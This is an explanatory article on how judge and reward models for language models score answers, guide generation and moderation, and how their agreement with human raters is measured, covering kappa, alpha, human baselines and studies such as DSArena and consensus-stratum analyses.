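# Why reasoning judge models disagree with human raters, and how to calibrate them for guiding generation and moderation

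## How judge models score answers and steer output

A judge model scores or compares the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build judges because people cannot read everything a language model writes. Human raters compare a limited number of answers, and the judge applies their preferences to answers no person has seen. The most common name for a judge is "reward model", and *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists "verifier" and "evaluator".

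Judge models became important in training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where their scores serve as the reward used to adjust a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A judge can also work later, while the system is answering users. This is inference-time alignment, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) defines as changing how the base model produces text without changing its weights. The judge may pick one of several draft answers or hold back a harmful one. Its choice determines what the user sees, usually without human review, so any disagreement with human opinion affects the user directly.

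### One prompt, three judges

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A offers sympathy and three short pieces of advice in a bulleted list. Answer B explains that anxiety about public speaking is a physiological response involving the amygdala, and tells the user to practise more. The reference verdict favours A for its empathy.

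A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer and writes no text. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a score in place of the next word. Suppose it reads the prompt with answer A and returns 1.2, then reads the prompt with answer B and returns 0.4. To turn these scores into a prediction about people, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

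P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the difference of 0.8 in the example gives 0.69.

The model is trained with the same formula. Each example holds a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. The loss here is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, if the rater chose B. A larger loss leads to a larger correction to the weights. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, these corrections push the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, as an early example of a language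 model trained using such a score.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, which is a problem for anyone who wants to block every answer below a fixed score. Using a single number also greatly simplifies human preferences. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that real preferences drift, depend on framing, have many dimensions and can even be intransitive (A over B, B over C, C over A). Single scores cannot reproduce such a cycle. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, ask in what sense a true numerical reward exists if comparisons are the only evidence of it.

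A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text. The simplest kind answers at once. Its prompt contains the user's message, both answers and some instructions, and its output is a single token (a word or piece of a word), "A" or "B". The instructions in *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, list five criteria in order, starting with safety and accuracy, and tell the judge to ignore the length of the answers and the order they appear in. The model assigns a probability to each possible token, so the verdict comes with a measure of strength. If "A" gets 0.9 and "B" gets 0.1, the natural logarithm of their ratio is 2.2, which corresponds to the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula.

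A reasoning judge gets the same input but writes a rationale before its verdict. For example, it might write that A acknowledges the user's distress while B lectures, and then output "A". The verdict depends on the rationale as well as the two answers. Because language models normally generate text with some randomness, a second run can produce a different rationale and even the opposite verdict. A reasoning judge also uses more compute. One that Zhu and colleagues measured wrote about 900 tokens per comparison on a standard benchmark, compared with one token for a judge that answers immediately.

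### What the training rewards

Whether a judge's rationale explains its verdict depends on how developers trained the judge, and the usual training method gives little reason to think it does.

*ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical first stage of training. The data contain a question, candidate answers and the correct choice, but no reasoning to imitate. For each comparison, the judge generates a group of outputs, each with a rationale followed by a verdict. Only outputs whose verdict matches the correct choice earn a reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each reward with the group average and makes the better outputs, including their rationales, more probable. If the verdicts are all right or all wrong, the rewards are identical and there is nothing to learn from, so training skips that comparison.

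This is outcome-only training, and no step in it checks the reasoning. A rationale that praises A for its empathy gets the same reward as one that praises A for its bullet points, so a judge can learn to give right verdicts for wrong reasons. In a later stage, Chen and colleagues filter the rationales that led to the correct choice. They multiply the mean probability the model gave to the rationale's tokens by the mean probability it gave to the answer's tokens, and keep the rationale with the highest product. But this measures how confidently the model wrote the rationale, so a fluent rationale with bad reasoning can still pass.

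Two projects from 2026 reward judges for their reasons as well as their verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge recovers the human raters' reasons, with extra credit for listing them early. Lai and colleagues give the reward only if the verdict is right and a second model finds that the rationale matches a reference. Both methods need a written reason for every label, but many preference datasets contain only the labels. Wang and colleagues used a dataset in which experts had explained their choices, while Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write the references.

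### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and votes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes a structured rationale. The judge first writes principles, which are its criteria for this particular prompt. It then critiques each answer against those principles, and finally gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. For the failed presentation, its principles might be emotional support and practical usefulness, and its scores might be 8 for A and 4 for B.

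The quality of the principles affects how accurately a judge scores. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged a set of difficult chat comparisons. It chose the answer labelled best 76.1% of the time with no principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% when the researchers filtered those principles to keep only the ones that had led to correct scores. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller Google model on which they built their main judge, scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same three conditions. The filter requires knowing the right answers, so it cannot be used on new prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge to write better principles by itself. The training begins with examples that the researchers filtered by outcome and continues with reinforcement learning, in which an output receives +1 if the answer labelled best gets the top score and −1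 otherwise. This training, too, rewards only the outcome and never scores the principles and critiques separately.

At run time, the judge can vote by scoring the same answers up to 32 times and adding up each answer's scores. The answers are shuffled so that position does not favour one of them. Suppose that three runs score A and B at 8 and 4, 7 and 6, and 6 and 7. A wins by 21 to 17, even though the third run scored B higher. Adding also produces finer distinctions, since 32 scores between 1 and 10 can sum to anything from 32 to 320. Repetition does not help a scalar reward model, because it returns the same number every time.

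Averaged over four test sets, a single run of DeepSeek-GRM picked the labelled answer 67.9% of the time. Voting across eight runs raised this to 70.6%, and across 32 runs to 71.0%. The researchers then added a second judge, a scalar model that estimates whether each run's principles and critiques are sound. When they discarded the lower-rated half of the runs before the vote, accuracy rose to 72.0% with eight runs and 72.8% with 32.

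### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric scoring

DeepSeek-GRM scores pointwise, giving each answer its own score, while a pairwise judge only picks the better of two answers. The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging is separate from the choice between scalar and generative judges. The two choices are easy to confuse because a Bradley–Terry model learns from pairs and then scores answers one at a time.

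A pairwise judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but it can't score a single answer. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes building a ranking from pairwise verdicts through votes or a tournament. Comparing every pair becomes laborious with many candidates, since 16 answers require 120 comparisons but only 16 pointwise scores. Some tasks also require an absolute score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) has judges mark one student's solution against a reference answer, with partial credit for incomplete steps, so there is no second solution to compare.

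In rubric scoring, the judge checks an answer against a list of separate, explicit criteria, which may be weighted. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model writes three to five criteria for every prompt and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A rubric for the presentation prompt might give 5 points for acknowledging the user's feelings, 3 for a workable next step and 2 for avoiding a lecture. Answer A would get all 10 points, and Answer B would get 3 for recommending practice.

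Such a list makes a verdict easier to inspect, but the judge's quality now depends on whoever wrote the list. *RankBuffer* gives its model seven ranked answers to the prompt before the model writes any criteria. This seems wise, because *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that rubrics written from the prompt alone could make a judge perform worse than it would with no rubric.

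### Where a judge acts at run time

The most common method is best-of-n, in which the system generates n candidate answers to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block distinguish the judge's score (the proxy reward) from the quality it is meant to track (the true reward). Best-of-n maximises the proxy reward, which does not guarantee a high true reward. The risk grows with n, because the highest-scoring answer is more often one whose faults the judge misses. The method needs no access to the language model's internals, but it must generate n answers to deliver one. Some variants reduce this computation by scoring partial drafts and abandoning the weak ones early.

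A judge can also guide an answer before it is finished. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) applies this to models that describe images. The system samples several continuations of a partial answer, scores each, keeps the best, and repeats until the text ends. The score combines two judges, one that penalises mention of objects that are not in the picture and one that rewards mention of objects that are. The operator can shift the weight between them without retraining anything. A fragment's score also depends on how well formed it is, so a promising continuation can be rejected because it was cut off in the middle of a word. Scoring longer pieces reduces this problem but leaves fewer chances to correct course.

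Revision uses the judge's written rationale because a score alone doesn't show what to change. The judge writes a critique that identifies a fault and suggests a fix, the system adds the critique to the prompt, and the language model tries again. The judge may be the same model that wrote the answer, but Wu reports that general language models, especially small ones, struggle to find and correct their own mistakes without outside feedback.

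Finally, a judge can block content or let it pass. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a two-stage system for domains such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss little, flag content in the domain. A reasoning judge then checks that content against a detailed taxonomy to determine the response. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, the openly available version classifies content against whatever written policy the operator supplies, with low, medium or high reasoning effort. Moderation often involves a single piece of content with nothing to rank it against, so the judge's verdict must be meaningful on its own.

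### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

A developer who calls a judge "good" may have any of three properties in mind. Agreement is how often the judge's verdicts match those of human raters. Accuracy about facts is how often the judge favours the answer that is in fact correct, whatever raters think of it. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a judge states and the frequencies that follow: among all the comparisons where it gives A a probability of 0.8, raters should prefer A in about 80%. (Calibration can equally refer to facts, so it is worth saying which outcome the probability is about.)

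The PPE benchmark measures agreement with human raters on crowd-sourced preferences and accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. In the results that Liu and colleagues compiled, GPT-4o matched the human preference in 67.1% of comparisons. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters agree with one another. On the checkable tasks, GPT-4o picked the correct answer only 57.6% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A scalar reward model that the researchers trained for comparison did about as well on preferences (68.3%) but much better on the checkable tasks (66.7%). DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% on the checkable tasks, but 91.6% when the researchers supplied a reference answer, so its weakness was evidently in working out the right answer rather than recognising it.

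A judge can become miscalibrated without changing how it ranks answers. The scalar model that scored the two answers 1.2 and 0.4 gave the first a 0.69 probability of being preferred. Suppose that probability is well calibrated, so that raters prefer the first answer in 69% of such cases. Multiplying all the model's scores by five gives 6 and 2, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference of 4 into a probability of 0.98. The rankings and the agreement with raters stay the same, and best-of-n returns the same answer, as Sriraman and Block note of any positive rescaling. But the probability is now close to 1 even though almost a third of raters disagree, so a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person would miss this one. A judge can also be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. This happens when it reports 0.5 for every pair and the order of the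 answers is random.

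## Measuring agreement against what human raters achieve

To interpret a figure like GPT-4o's 67.1% agreement with human preferences, a developer needs a human baseline, which is how well one human rater agrees with the others on the same items. The developer samples cases from real use, has several people rate each case independently, and runs the judge on the same cases. The developer then compares the judge's agreement with the raters to the human baseline.

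The cases should come from real use because agreement depends heavily on how hard they are. The claim that judges agree with people more than 80% of the time goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which GPT-4 matched 85% of expert votes while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. Both figures leave out ties. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement also ranged from 70% for chatbots of similar strength to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. A judge that picks among several drafts from one model rarely gets such easy pairs, so a test on mismatched models would flatter it. (Whether it can order those drafts at all needs a separate test.)

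### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and the judge, give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. If 10% of the messages on a platform violate its policy, a judge that labels every message harmless will agree with an accurate moderator 90% of the time without catching any violations.

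Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. For the judge that never flags anything, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which equals p_o, so kappa is 0. Two moderators who each flag 10% of messages and agree on 90% of them have a p_e of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.44. If they were instead choosing between two answers and each moderator picked each answer half the time, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

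Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed within items, and D_e is the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Kappa compares two raters, while alpha can handle any number, even when some ratings are missing. Alpha can also treat a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5.

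Correcting for chance can reverse which of two tasks shows better agreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They agreed on 88% of labels for fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73. For commercial issues they agreed on 90%, but alpha was only 0.37. Few of those texts were about commercial issues, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

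Chance-corrected agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed some of the MT-Bench votes, including 26 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and a weaker model on which the human raters were unanimous. GPT-4 matched the human raters 85% of the time, yet alpha was −0.05. This is because GPT-3.5 had won 92% of these comparisons, and two raters who each picked it at random 92% of the time would also agree about 85% of the time. For a developer who only wants to know which model is better, that alpha greatly understates how useful GPT-4 is as a judge. It is safest to report percent agreement, a chance-corrected figure and the share of each label together.

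Elangovan and colleagues also point out that these statistics were designed for people, whose mistakes tend to be random. A judge model's mistakes are often systematic, and neither kappa nor alpha will reveal a bias such as always favouring longer answers.

Correlation is another common measure, but it is less strict than agreement. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point below the raters correlates perfectly with them despite never giving the same score. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a check based on kappa, for which the human baseline was 0.801.

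### What 66% agreement can mean

A single vote is a noisy sign of what people in general prefer. Suppose that each rater matches the majority view 80% of the time, independently of the others. When there are only two options, two raters agree if both match the majority view or both depart from it:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Even a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with only 80% of single votes. A judge that matches the majority view with probability q agrees with single votes at a rate of 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). If that rate is 66%, the judge seems to be wrong a third of the time, but q is about 0.77, close to the 0.8 that a typical rater achieves.

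The result depends on the baseline, however:

| How often each rater matches the majority view | How often two raters agree | How often a judge with 66% agreement matches the majority view |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 77% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% |

The same 66% agreement could come from a judge that is much better or much worse than a single human rater. The calculation is rough, since it assumes every item is equally hard and the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters'. But it shows that readers can learn very little about a judge from an agreement figure without a baseline.

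Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a 66% agreement rate is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 500), or 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. With 100 comparisons, the interval is about 9 points either way. The estimate of how often the judge matches the majority view is less certain. In the 80% row, the 4-point margin grows to about 7 points, so the judge's true figure could be from 70% to 84%, even if the human baseline is known exactly.

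### Comparing like with like

The judge and the human raters should be scored against the same kind of target. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI, compares each with one human rater at a time. Six people each labelled 30 model responses as violating or not violating a rubric, with two people on every response. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). But the human figure comes from only 90 comparisons and has a sampling error of more than 6 points, so the judge could be as good as a person or clearly worse.

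*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) makes a less fair comparison. Its raters chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge matched their majority vote 72.0% of the time, while pairs of raters agreed only 56.0% of the time, and the paper describes the judge as substantially above the human baseline. But a majority vote is less noisy than a single vote, so it is easier to match. Under the simple model above, raters who agree with each other 56% of the time match the majority view about 67% of the time, which would cut the judge's lead from 16 points to 5. The paper also includes a better test, which removes one rater at a time and compares that rater and the judge with the remaining raters. The judge did at least as well as the removed rater in 84.1% of these comparisons, so it may well be better than a typical rater here, though by much less than the 16-point gap suggests.

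A developer who wants a yes-or-no answer can use a statistical test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed one for datasets in which the same people rate every item. Crowdsourced datasets rarely meet that requirement, so *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) dropped it. Its procedure draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates alpha, then replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and recalculates it. After 300 such draws, the judge passes if the swap raised disagreement (1 − α) by less than a tenth in at least 95% of them. About 100 items are often enough.

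Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs, or 47% when each used its best prompting method. Results depended most on the task. Every model passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others, which included persuasion and hate speech. On the one dataset with known correct labels, eight of the nine set-ups at least as accurate as a person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

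Passing the test means little if the raters barely agree with each other, which is common for preferences. Human alpha was 0.28 on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between model answers, and below 0.2 on most of the other preference datasets. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2.

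Recent models reach the human baseline on some tasks. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 of them on the political science texts. In the seven studies where the human raters agreed most, human alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the raters. In the other seven, human alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. But the three raters had no training or practice round, and a trained team would probably have agreed more, which would have raised the baseline. Deciding whether a text mentions taxes is also quite different from deciding how good an answer is.

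### DSArena: three judges against real users

DSArena, a website that compares AI systems for data analysis, provides good recent figures on judges choosing between long, open-ended answers. A user uploads a dataset and a question, two models each produce a complete report, and the user votes for one without knowing which model wrote it. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months, covering 12 models. They then gave 500 of the comparisons to three judges. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user's vote 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. The best and worst judges differ by only five comparisons, which is too few to justify preferring any of them.

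The disagreements follow a pattern. Sun and colleagues measured nine features of each report and counted how often users and judges chose the report with more of each:

| Feature of the chosen report | Users | Average of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More tool calls (steps such as running code) | 60.6% | 67.9% |
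| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

The gap for figures was 13.0 points, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 19.6. The gaps for word count and number of tables were under 3 points, so users did not simply prefer more material. Across all the votes, more figures were associated with winning even after Sun and colleagues adjusted for the competing models and the other eight features. The judges' written explanations put more weight on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

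In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, while the judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. In one survival analysis, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges preferred the other report. Two of them said it handled incomplete observations properly and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The judges themselves decided which reports were more correct, so their tendency to vote for those reports is unsurprising and does not show that they were right and the users wrong. An independent statistician would have to assess which reports were more correct.

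The disagreements also change which models rank highest. Sun and colleagues ranked the models separately by the users' votes and by each judge's votes on the same 500 comparisons. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the users' ranking was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the difference from the users' ranking is noise, because two sets of 500 human votes would not produce identical rankings either. Still, a developer who chose a model by a judge's ranking could easily choose one that users like less.

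DSArena has only one vote per comparison, so it has no human baseline. The judges are close to human level if two users would agree on 68% of these pairs, but far below it if they would agree on 82%. Finding out would require showing the same reports to several more people. Those people would not have the original user's stake in the question, so they might agree with that user less often than with one another.

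### Pooled labels and contested items

When a dataset has several ratings per item, researchers usually combine them into a pooled label, such as the majority vote or the median, and treat it as the right answer. They then calculate one agreement figure for all the items, which doesn't separate those on which the raters were unanimous from those on which they were sharply divided.

Elangovan and colleagues showed how that figure can mislead. They used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge on MNLI, a dataset in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, the judge's alpha against the majority label was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. On the 58% of items where the people were unanimous, the judge's alpha was 0.83 and the people's was 1.00. On the most contested items, the judge's was 0.37 and the people's was 0.04. The judge therefore appeared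 to match people overall because of the items on which they disagreed most.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether judges really are better on such items. It re-analysed three software engineering datasets, each with the judge that had performed best in the original study. Six people rated each of 400 commit messages (notes that programmers attach to a code change) on what changed and, separately, on why. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, and nine rated the readability of each of 124 code snippets.

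He et al. sorted the items into three consensus strata. For commit messages, these were high (all six scores were the same), partial (the scores spanned one point) and low (they spanned two or more). Within each stratum, they measured how well the judge agreed with the pooled label (the median score). Comparing that result with agreement among the raters, as is usual, creates the mismatch found in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, because the judge is compared with a smoothed label while the raters are compared with one another's individual scores.

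To fix this, they hold out each rater in turn and compare that person's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. The matched gap is the held-out human's alpha minus the judge's, so a positive gap means the human did better.

| Task and stratum | Share of items | Judge against pooled label | Among human raters | Held-out human against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, why: all | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
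| High | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Low | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Commit messages, what: all | 100% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| High | 8.5% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial | 46.5% | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Low | 45% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Python summaries, adequacy of content: all | 100% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| High | 32% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial | 56% | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
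| Low | 12% | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Readability: all | 100% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| High | 48% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Partial | 45% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Low | 7% | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.40 |

The rows for all items show how much the baseline matters. On readability, Mistral Large appears to beat the human raters, 0.28 to 0.23, but it trails a held-out human, 0.28 to 0.40. With only 124 snippets, the latter difference is not statistically significant. On the "why" of commit messages, GPT-4 goes from slightly ahead to slightly behind when the baseline is a held-out human. In the low stratum of that task, its lead shrinks from more than 20 points to 6, and the 6-point lead is also not significant.

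On the most contested Python summaries, though, the held-out human does no better than before, and GPT-4-turbo still leads by 43 points. Each summary has three raters, so holding one out leaves the median of only two scores, which is hardly less noisy than a single score.

### Why a judge can seem to win on contested items

The remaining lead comes largely from how the items were selected. A summary enters the low stratum because its raters gave different scores, so measured agreement among those same raters is bound to be low. The judge's score played no part in the selection, so the selection doesn't force the judge's agreement with the raters to be low.

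Elangovan and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that labels at random. When only the yes-or-no items on which two people disagree are counted, the people's agreement with each other is 0%. The judge's label always matches one of the two, so its average agreement with them is 50%. The judge therefore appears far better than a human, although its labels are unrelated to the items.

He and colleagues checked for this effect by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one of the three raters of each summary and used the other two to decide which summaries were contested. The held-out rater led the other two by 39 points on the Python summaries and 48 on the Java ones. GPT-4-turbo, tested the same way, led by only 30 and 26. Since an ordinary rater shows a larger lead, the judge's lead is not evidence that it judges better.

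For a cleaner check, He and colleagues used three of the six commit-message raters to sort the items and the other three to measure agreement, then averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the sorting group. GPT-4's lead on contested "why" items fell to 3 points. It still had a small lead of 7 points when they compared it directly with individual raters, so the judge may be about as good as a person on those items, but it is hard to argue that it is much better.

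Selection also distorts the high stratum, but in the opposite direction. When the stratum contains only unanimous items, human alpha is 1.00 by definition, and no judge can exceed that. He and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with strata that did not depend on the held-out rater. Human alpha on the high-consensus commit messages dropped to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly worse than the human raters on both. On readability, however, Mistral Large's shortfall fell from 27 points to 13 and was no longer significant. The gaps in the high rows of the table are thus upper estimates.

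Newer models did not change the overall result. He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two systems that combine the verdicts of several agents. Over all items, each of the five beat the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. The three models used the original studies' prompts word for word, and might have done better with prompts written for them. The two multi-agent systems reached the human baseline on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46 against 0.40, so whether a judge is good enough evidently depends on the task.

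A table of strata is awkward for ranking several judges, so He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA):

HCA = Σ w_i (R_i − J_i) / Σ w_i (R_i − H_i)

For item i, H_i is the average distance between two human scores, J_i is the average distance between the judge's score and a human score, and R_i is the average distance between a random scorer's score and a human score. The weight w_i is R_i − H_i, or zero if the difference is negative. A score of 0 means the judge is no better than random, and 1 means it is as close to individual raters as they are to one another.

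Suppose all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common and three people all give an answer 5. A random scorer is 2 points away from them on average and they agree exactly, so the answer's weight is 2. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 give a weight of 0.67. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 give a weight of zero, because the people are further from one another than a random scorer is from them. A judge that gives 4 to each of the first two answers gets an HCA of 0.60. On the real commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.87 for "why" and 0.75 for "what". On readability, most judges' intervals overlap widely, because the human raters were only slightly closer to one another than a random scorer was to them.

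### What an agreement report needs

An agreement figure is interpretable only if the report gives readers enough information to judge the comparison behind it:

- where the items came from, how many there were, and what happened to ties;
- who the raters were, how many rated each item, and whether they had the same instructions as the judge;
- the judge's exact version, its prompt, and the number of runs per item;
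- percent agreement and either kappa or alpha, together with the share of each label;
- the human baseline on the same items, with the held-out person and the judge facing the same kind of target;
- intervals for the judge's figure, the human figure and the gap between them, calculated by resampling whole items so that ratings of the same item stay together;
- results by consensus stratum, with the number of items in each, and a check with a person in the judge's place before any claim that the judge is better on contested items.

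He and colleagues also ask researchers to publish every individual rating. Readers can then recalculate the baseline, draw the strata differently or try another statistic, none of which is possible with pooled labels alone.

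## Disagreement that comes from the human labels

When a judge model disagrees with a human label, either the judge or the rater may have made a mistake. The rater may also have valued a different quality, or the instructions may have allowed either label. The cause matters because retraining a judge on mistaken labels teaches it to repeat the mistakes.

How often people disagree about the same items is an early clue to whether the human labels are the source of disagreement with the judge. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a judge to label whether a language model held its position or gave in when challenged. Kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and those people. The paper concluded that the main problem was ambiguity near the boundary between labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from kappas of 0.54 between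 people and 0.52 between a person and the judge.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because the first comparison rests on 30 items and equal kappas do not mean that the judge and the people had trouble with the same ones. Finding the cause requires examining the items themselves.

### Raters who weigh the same qualities differently

Two people can agree on the strengths and weaknesses of two answers and still prefer different ones. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 21 judge models. They separate perception (which answer is clearer, more specific or more correct) from prioritization (how much each quality counts). For 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, they asked the judges for an overall verdict and, separately for each of 87 attributes, which answer had more of it.

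In one pair, both answers proposed a home workout. Of 19 judges, 8 preferred answer A and 11 preferred B. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found A more insightful.

Cao and colleagues found wider evidence that judges agree more on attributes than on overall verdicts. They picked out 11,524 disputed pairs, on which at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict chose the less popular answer. Any two judges agreed on 49.8% of overall verdicts but on 84.3% of attributes. Selecting disputed pairs lowered agreement on overall verdicts, but it did not force agreement on attributes to be high. On 21 disputed cases, seven human raters also agreed less on overall verdicts (57.6%) than on attributes (92.8%). The researchers chose those cases, and two or three attributes for each, to make the differences easy to inspect, so attribute agreement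 would probably be lower on ordinary cases.

The 84.3% counts only attribute comparisons in which each judge gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. On the disputed pairs, both judges did so in only 18.7% of attribute comparisons. When Cao and colleagues kept unresolved answers as a third category, over the full collection, the pattern reversed, and judges agreed less on attributes (mean kappa 0.43) than on overall verdicts (0.49). Judges seldom contradict each other about which answer has more of a quality, but they often disagree about whether there is a clear difference. They also agree less on some of the attributes that matter most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

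To measure priorities, the researchers fitted a formula to each judge's verdicts:

P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d is +1 if the judge rates A higher on an attribute, −1 if it rates B higher, and 0 if it gives no stable answer. Each w is the weight of one attribute, and b is a constant. Suppose only two attributes matter in the workout example. A judge with a weight of 1.5 for insight and 0.5 for specificity has a 0.73 probability of choosing A. Swapping the weights lowers the probability to 0.27, even though the d values are the same. The fitted weights were stable within each judge (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99 across two halves of the data) but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61.

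Human raters also differ in how they perceive answers, at least on broad criteria. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed MultiPref, in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. They looked at comparisons where one answer won on at least one criterion and lost on none, so the weight given to each criterion could not affect the result. Raters' overall choices contradicted their own criterion scores in 0.6% of 2,707 such comparisons. The figure was 28.8% when the researchers used the average scores of the other three raters instead. Raters may have adjusted their criterion scores to fit a choice they had already made, which would make the 0.6% too low. Even so, a developer can't assume that everyone sees the same answer as more helpful.

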